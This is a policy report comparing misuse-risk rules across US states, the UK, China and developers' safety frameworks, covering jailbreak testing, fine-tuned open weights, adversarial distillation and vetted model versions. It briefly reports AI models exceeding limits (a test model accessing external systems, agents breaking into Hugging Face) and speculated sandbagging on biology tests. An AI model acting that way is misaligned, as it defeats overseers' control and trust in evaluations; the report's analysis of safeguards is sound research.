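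The framework's exemption for open models bears directly on fine-tuning. Officials told American companies at a meeting on 4 August that the framework wouldn't apply to open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a broader exemption for cheaper open models in general.

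For Chinese models the exemption changes little, because their developers were unlikely to volunteer for a test run by American intelligence officials. It is harder to defend for an American developer about to publish weights, because the government would skip a model that nobody can recall while testing one that its developer can repair or withdraw. A supporter could reply that open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so tests of closed models show what is coming. Those tests would give defenders an early warning, but they wouldn't show what people could do with a particular open model after retraining it. The government could also test weights without anybody's permission once they are public, but that would be too late to affect the release.

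### The status of NIST AI 800-1

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from NIST, is still the federal document that deals most directly with misuse. GovAI's researchers, CDT and Data & Society commented on it in 2024. It is guidance, so no developer has to follow it.

The definition that NIST took from the 2023 presidential order counts a model as dual-use even if its developer supplies it with safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities. Together with the definition's wording on models that someone could easily modify, this means that refusals and classifiers don't take a model out of scope. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the definition's legal basis but doesn't prevent NIST from using it.

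NIST issued a second draft in the same month. It put more weight on marginal risk, covered open models in more detail, added advice on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and extended the guidance to other companies in the supply chain. The last change partly met a request from Schuett and colleagues, who wanted original developers to take additional steps against risks from downstream development and wanted downstream developers to adopt the guidance where appropriate. They had also warned NIST against basing release decisions only on estimates of probability and harm, and suggested adding thresholds for dangerous capabilities. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

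### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

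The bill required the developer to test for the risks of changes made after training, and extended the developer's duty of care to "covered model derivatives", which included copies that other people had fine-tuned. The original developer stopped being responsible for a copy in this way only if whoever modified it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million, which made them the developer of a new covered model.

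At the computing price assumed in the EU example, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the limit on operations would have decided most cases. For an original model that took 10^26 operations, the limit is also very close to the EU's later threshold of one third. As an indicator of danger, it has the same weakness as the EU threshold, but SB 1047 made up for that by stating who is responsible for retraining below the limit. The biology start-up that METR imagined would have been responsible for its model only if it had retrained on that scale. Otherwise, the developer who published the weights would have had to show reasonable care.

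Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised it for regulating models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. His objection is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context, and it leaves open who should assess misuse.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which has applied since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and must publish a summary of their assessments with each new frontier model. The law doesn't set a level of risk above which they must withhold a model.

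Whether misuse counts depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of these:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a crime such as murder or extortion if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
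- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The weapons item clearly covers malicious users, and nothing in it excludes those who jailbreak or retrain the model. The cyberattack item is much narrower because it excludes attacks carried out under human oversight, such as when a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid. People also guided the model by hand in the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5. So California's law mostly doesn't require developers to assess the risk that most alarmed the federal government.

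The damage must also come from a single incident, so many small extortions could together do more than $1 billion of damage without any of them counting.

SB 53 also contains a limited marginal-risk test. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline therefore includes textbooks and websites but not rivals' models, which avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with every release. Under this test, Anthropic could not have used its main argument about Fable 5, which relied on what GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do.

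SB 53 covers modified models in much less detail than its predecessor. When adding up the computing power a developer has used, it includes fine-tuning and any other further training the developer applies to an earlier model. It does not specify who must assess copies that third parties later alter. "Foreseeable" risk from "deployment" could be read to include what people will do with published weights, and that reading fits the law's purpose, but a developer that ignored fine-tuning in its framework would not clearly be breaking the law.

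Neither Californian text covers Model V, the flaw-finding model from the earlier examples. Training it took 3 × 10^25 operations, which is enough for the EU's rules to apply but less than a third of California's limit.

### New York and the intervening human actor

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, addressed third-party misuse more precisely than any of these laws. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" would count as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

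This is close to how American courts treat crimes by third parties. "Probable consequence" is a demanding standard, because a developer can easily foresee that somebody will try to misuse a strong hacking model, but a billion-dollar attack is harder to call probable. The last condition would have been awkward to apply to open-weight models. A developer could have argued that no design prevents retraining, and a critic could have answered that keeping the weights private would prevent it.

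The original text of the Act, which contained the clause about intervening actors, also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with language modelled on SB 53. They removed the prohibition and appear to have removed the clause too. The clause matters less in a disclosure law, which doesn't have to assign fault for a harm, but it was the only American text that specified when developers are responsible for a stranger's misuse. The amended Act applies from 1 January 2027.

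The American rules differ most in what they make a developer do after it has thought about misuse.

| Rule | Must the developer assess misuse? | Must it publish anything? | What if the result is bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, including fine-tuned copies | A redacted safety protocol | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | As far as its own framework provides, for catastrophic risks | The framework and a summary of each assessment | The law doesn't forbid release |
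| RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Much as in California | The law doesn't forbid release |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No; the government tests hacking ability if the developer agrees | No | The order creates no power to block, but Commerce has used export law |

A duty to publish can still improve an assessment, because a company that has to publish a summary will want the assessment to look respectable. But a developer can satisfy SB 53 by writing a narrow framework and following it. Because a developer that promises to test against fine-tuning and then doesn't may be breaking the law, cautious developers have a reason to promise less.

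### The United Kingdom

Britain has the most experienced government testers, but no law obliges developers to use them. AISI examines models before release by agreement with the companies. Anthropic says AISI was one of the groups that red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards before launch. AISI can't demand access to a model, delay a release or make a company publish the results, so the developer decides how much AISI's findings about jailbreaks affect a release.

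In May 2024, the British government got leading developers to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which it hosted with South Korea. The commitments say that risk assessments should consider how well safeguards reduce the risks of a model's "foreseeable use and misuse". The signatories also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The wording is as broad as anything in EU law, but the commitments are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds.

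The UK's binding duty comes from the Online Safety Act 2023. A company whose service lets people share content with each other, or search the internet, must assess the risk that people will use it for illegal purposes. It must do this again before making any significant change to the service's design, such as adding an image generator to a social network. The duty therefore covers malicious users, and a company cannot use the service's intended purpose as a defence.

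The Grok scandal showed the Act's limits. In January 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, partly over whether it had assessed the risks before changing its service. But Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate the images people made with the separate Grok app, because of the way the Act treats chatbots. A private conversation with a model may involve neither sharing nor searching, so the same model could need a misuse assessment on one website but not on another. The government said the same month that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would still fall on whoever runs the service, so a developer that only publishes weights would probably not be covered.

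Testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material carried legal risk in Britain, so in November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers do it lawfully.

### China

China's binding rules also regulate services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment before launch and register its algorithm with the authorities. A provider that discovers people using its service for illegal activities must warn, restrict or cut off those users, keep records and report the activity. Most American rules require neither an assessment before launch nor action against misusers afterward.

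A Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025 requires providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Providers must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The second requirement, which Western rules lack, is sensible because it stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

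These tests are weak evidence about misuse, though. They mostly measure how the model responds to questions as written, and a determined user will rewrite them. Many of the 31 risks in the standard concern forbidden political content, discrimination and commercial violations, so a good score is little evidence of how the model handles requests about weapons or hacking. A model that fails on one question in 20 before anybody tries to jailbreak it would also be far less resistant than FAR.AI or AISI look for.

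Other rules apply directly to people who misuse AI. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, and nobody may maliciously remove the labels or supply tools for removing them.

A Chinese standards committee and the national cybersecurity response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. It covers the dangers that the binding rules mostly miss. It warns that AI could weaken control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also says that flaws in an open model spread to systems built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its concern about downstream modifiers is much the same as the EU code's, but the framework is guidance and doesn't require a developer to test an altered copy before publishing the model's weights.

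The Interim Measures don't clearly fill the gap, because they exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A company that runs a chatbot there has to get it assessed, but the Measures don't specifically address publishing the same model's weights for people abroad to download. American officials decided that their framework wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese law mainly protects users of services inside China, so Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, wasn't clearly covered by either. A customer in Brazil or Kenya who downloads the weights has to rely on whatever tests the developer chose to run.

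## What developers' published assessments cover

Where the law doesn't specify what an assessment must cover, developers usually decide this in their own safety frameworks. The leading companies' frameworks all cover deliberate misuse for a short list of extreme harms, such as biological weapons. For fraud, harassment and most other common misuse, the companies rely on terms of use, trained refusals and monitoring, and rarely say in advance what test result would stop a release.

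### Promises in the frameworks

For each dangerous capability, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to unilaterally. If a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to use classifiers at least as robust as its first generation and to keep testing for jailbreaks through red teams and bounties. At a higher threshold, where a model could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon, it recommends that even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights.

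None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking, even though a hacking jailbreak led to the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic tests its models for hacking and may discuss the results in its risk reports, but those reports only have to cover the threats behind the four thresholds.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the policy leaves too much to Anthropic, which promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. Outside review could address this objection, but Anthropic requires it only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information an outside researcher would need, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it.

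The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to describing a misuse test. OpenAI measures dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and matches its testing effort to the access attackers will have. For example, it fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss. The same principle should apply to a fine-tuning service, where customers can also train the model. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must then judge whether its safeguards against malicious users are sufficient.

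OpenAI may replace this version soon. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new one after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal hacking tests. Because that incident involved a model exceeding its limits, the revision may strengthen containment more than protections against misuse.

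Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts with models that have no additional mitigations, and identifies the critical capability levels at which they could cause severe harm. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before release. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Since April 2026, the company has also set lower "tracked" levels, which lead to a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

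The April version also raised the security standard for misuse risks. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. An assessment that relies on this standard therefore shouldn't assume that the model's weights are safe from an intelligence service.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Meta and xAI. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that leads to catastrophe. Its testers should give the model the tools an attacker might add and consider how Meta plans to release it. In August 2025, xAI set itself a limit requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This is about as strict as the Chinese standard,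 but it means little unless one knows how hard the testers tried to disguise the queries. FAR.AI later found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5.

| Framework | Abilities without safeguards | Safeguards under attack | Altered, stolen or released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Evidence about each model's capabilities in the risk reports | Red teams, bounties and monitoring of threats | Recommends a strong argument that theft won't lead to catastrophe, but doesn't guarantee one |
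| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tests on a version that almost never refuses | A judgement on whether safeguards are sufficient | Fine-tuning tests if OpenAI will release the weights; security controls against theft |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical levels defined without additional mitigations | A safety case at critical levels | A higher security standard for misuse risks |
| Meta, February 2025 | Tests with tools an attacker might add | A judgement on whether mitigations reduce the risk enough | The planned form of release affects the assessment |
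| xAI, August 2025 | Tests of dangerous knowledge | Fewer than one in 20 restricted queries answered | Security against theft by motivated attackers other than states |

These frameworks combine the first and third positions on misuse. The companies assess jailbreaks and malicious users regardless of their terms of use, but several also allow arguments about marginal risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly. If Anthropic wants to rely heavily on such an argument, its board and the trust must approve the report, which must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors. These conditions make the argument harder to use casually, but neither company specifies how much added risk would be too much.

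### Testing a model that doesn't refuse

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute used the standard in the EU's Code of Practice to compare what eight developers had reported about elicitation for a recent model, and found large differences.

| Developer and model | Elicitation methods the developer reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A version without refusals in weapons tests; prompts improved after studying failures; tools, longer thinking and repeated attempts |
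| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Versions without refusals, though OpenAI doesn't specify for which tests; tools and up to 12 attempts in hacking tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Supporting software and 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests; conversations over several turns |
| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok-4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None |

The comparison covers what companies reported, so a blank entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing. Meta, for example, said it had used expert-designed tests to check whether Llama 4 would help people make chemical or biological weapons. But if Meta doesn't explain how hard its testers tried to get the model to help, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the model couldn't help or refused to.

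The code gives fine-tuning as an example of good elicitation, but the only extra training described in the Institute's summaries is training that stops a model from refusing. None of the eight entries, including those for the three companies that reported their methods, mentions training a model on hacking examples or biology texts to see how much more dangerous it becomes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This omission is easier to excuse for a model that customers can't fine-tune than for Llama 4, R1 or GLM-4.6, whose weights anyone can download.

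DeepSeek had recognised both jailbreaking and fine-tuning as foreseeable routes to misuse. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it said that people could jailbreak the model to get plans for making explosives, and that fine-tuning could weaken a public model's protections. Z.ai has since co-written the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sets stricter thresholds for open weights. The Institute's comparison is a year old, so it is weak evidence of how either company tests its current models.

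### Safeguards one layer at a time

More recent tests of OpenAI's models show why it helps to examine safeguards separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of biological misuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same model:

- one without biological safeguards of any kind, to measure what the model can do
- one with the external classifiers switched off, to test the model's own refusals
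- others with the full safeguards that customers would get.

SecureBio received access on 26 October. An early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests in a test of "screening evasion", which presumably means getting around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused such requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

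All the versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have revealed no problems. The product would still have been less safe than it looked, because anyone who got past the classifiers would have met almost no further resistance. A release assessment that relies on several layers of protection should therefore test each layer without the others.

The results for the unguarded model are harder to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, SecureBio found improvements on some biology tests and declines on others, while another outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back, consciously or not. This is speculation, but an assessor making an inability argument would have to rule it out, because a version trained never to refuse may still underperform.

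OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the previous model, and includes both fixed jailbreak prompts and attacks that unfold over several turns. In a separate account of its release preparations, OpenAI says the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 per cent got through, and an attacker can keep trying. The classifiers and account monitoring might stop many of these attempts, so the figure is more useful for comparing two models than for estimating how often misuse will succeed.

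OpenAI has also begun testing for adversarial distillation, a kind of misuse in which someone trains a second model on the first model's answers. The second model can learn to hack without learning to refuse. A model's hidden reasoning is especially valuable for training a copy. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered this reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra, but in only 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra.

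Someone distilling a closed model can still train on the answers that every customer sees. OpenAI points out that a model trained on many harmless coding answers may pick up skills that are useful for attacks. Distillation therefore creates some of the same problems as open weights, because the developer can't monitor or repair the copy. An assessment that covers only theft of the weights misses distillation.

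Outside checks on misuse may not grow as fast as outside checks in general. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will get unusually deep access to its models and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes tasks that mostly concern whether models behave as OpenAI intends and whether monitoring would detect it if they didn't. That focus makes sense after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, but it leaves questions about malicious customers to groups such as SecureBio and AISI.

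OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now uses safety cases too, and that it evaluates both models and safeguards before each stage of development and release. A safety case covering both could answer many of the questions about misuse in one place, if OpenAI let outsiders read the argument as well as the test results.

### Harms that are too small to track

The frameworks' short lists leave out most of the misuse that ordinary people encounter. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and new technologies, tries to explain why in the 2026 preprint *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, some voluntarily and some to comply with the law.

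Maynard's main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI included it in the first version of its framework alongside weapons, hacking and model autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed it because the new version covered only severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Maynard accepts that these responses are real but notes that they are discretionary, with no published thresholds and no commitments about what OpenAI would do if a model crossed one.

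In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, which explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It brings back persuasion under the narrower name of harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, although OpenAI calls its approach to the subject exploratory. Maynard thinks the change came because regulators had begun to influence the list of risks, and he sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly increased in the meantime. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company chooses for itself and those that regulators choose for it.

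Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its voluntary framework in September 2025, which shows that a company can track such a risk without a separate legal document. But it did so only after signing the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assess that risk.

Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks companies tend to include in the frameworks they write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Roughly, a risk is likely to be left out if the company can't quantify it, if the damage falls below the company's threshold, if nobody can check what the company did about it, or if addressing it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

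The severity filter probably explains most of the omissions. A developer can easily measure how often an image generator undresses someone in a photograph, and an outsider can check the result. But neither a single picture nor a campaign of harassment comes close to meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Even the hospital extortion in the Model V example, at $26 million a year with the safeguards removed, would be thousands of times too small to qualify. OpenAI still tracks hacking because a model might do something much worse than extort money from hospitals.

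Fraud is a difficult case because many small frauds can add up to a very large sum. The companies could reasonably reply that they can improve how they handle fraud after release. A developer that publishes weights can't say the same, so it has more reason than other developers to assess common misuse before release.

Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion unconvincing too, though his objection is different. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he points out that the old critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on the scale the new framework requires. If so, the severity threshold didn't by itself justify removing persuasion, because OpenAI could have kept the critical level and dropped the lower ones.

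Maynard relies on what the companies wrote, which is good evidence of when a risk disappeared from their frameworks but weaker evidence of why. He started from an earlier paper he had developed with Claude Fable 5, a product of one of the four companies, and spent three days rewriting it himself. The main facts about persuasion don't depend on that draft, because the dated frameworks are public.

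Developers test for some misuses that their frameworks leave out. The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests of how the model handles difficult prompts, images and users under 18, in addition to the assessment of severe risks. OpenAI's earlier cards reported how often models complied with requests for harassment or sexual content. But a company can publish a bad result on such tests and still release the model without breaking its framework. The EU's new ban has removed that choice for intimate images.

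### One model in two versions

A developer can make the assessment easier by releasing the same model twice, with strong safeguards for the public and weaker ones for customers it has vetted. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI takes a similar approach with GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan to reduce refusals on hacking only for a small group with separate approval, while still monitoring those users and restricting the most dangerous help.

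Releasing separate public and restricted versions narrows what the developer has to show for each. For the public version, it has to show that the safeguards hold against anyone with an account. It can set its classifiers to block a lot of legitimate security work, because defenders who need to do that work can apply for the restricted version, which also gives them less reason to look for jailbreaks. For the restricted version, the developer has to show that it vets customers properly, that outsiders can't easily take over their accounts, and that monitoring would catch an employee who misuses one. It hardly needs to argue that this version refuses anything.

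The case for releasing a model can depend heavily on vetting its customers. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, to find and exploit software flaws. The model helped produce working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, so a public release would be very hard to defend. OpenAI started with selected members of its programme for authorised security work and planned to include all approved members within weeks. An argument based on a few well-known customers becomes weaker with each expansion, so the assessment should state how many customers it assumes, and of what kind.

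The two claims aren't independent, because both versions share the same abilities. A universal jailbreak of the public version would give everyone roughly what the vetted customers have, and a thief who stole the weights could ignore both sets of safeguards.

The risks also add up. Suppose the developer of Model V offers the guarded interface to the public and an unguarded version to approved security firms. In the earlier calculation, 100 novices a year tried to extort money from hospitals, and the guarded model added $4 million of damage, below the $5 million threshold. Suppose ten of the 100 gain access to an approved firm's account.

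| Group | Added chance of success | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 novices with the guarded version | 2 percentage points | $3.6 million |
| 10 novices with the unguarded version | 12.3 percentage points | $2.5 million |
| Total | | $6.1 million |

Each version passes if the developer assesses it separately, but the release as a whole fails. If monitoring stopped half the intruders before they succeeded, the total would fall to about $4.8 million and the release would pass. The developer therefore needs a single assessment that covers both versions and includes evidence about stolen accounts as well as jailbreaks.

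Some companies now also vary safeguards between users of the same version. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can adjust the model's behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This spares most customers unnecessary refusals, but a test from a flagged account would make the model look safer than it is against an attacker who hasn't been flagged. Testers should therefore use accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts, as a careful criminal probably would.
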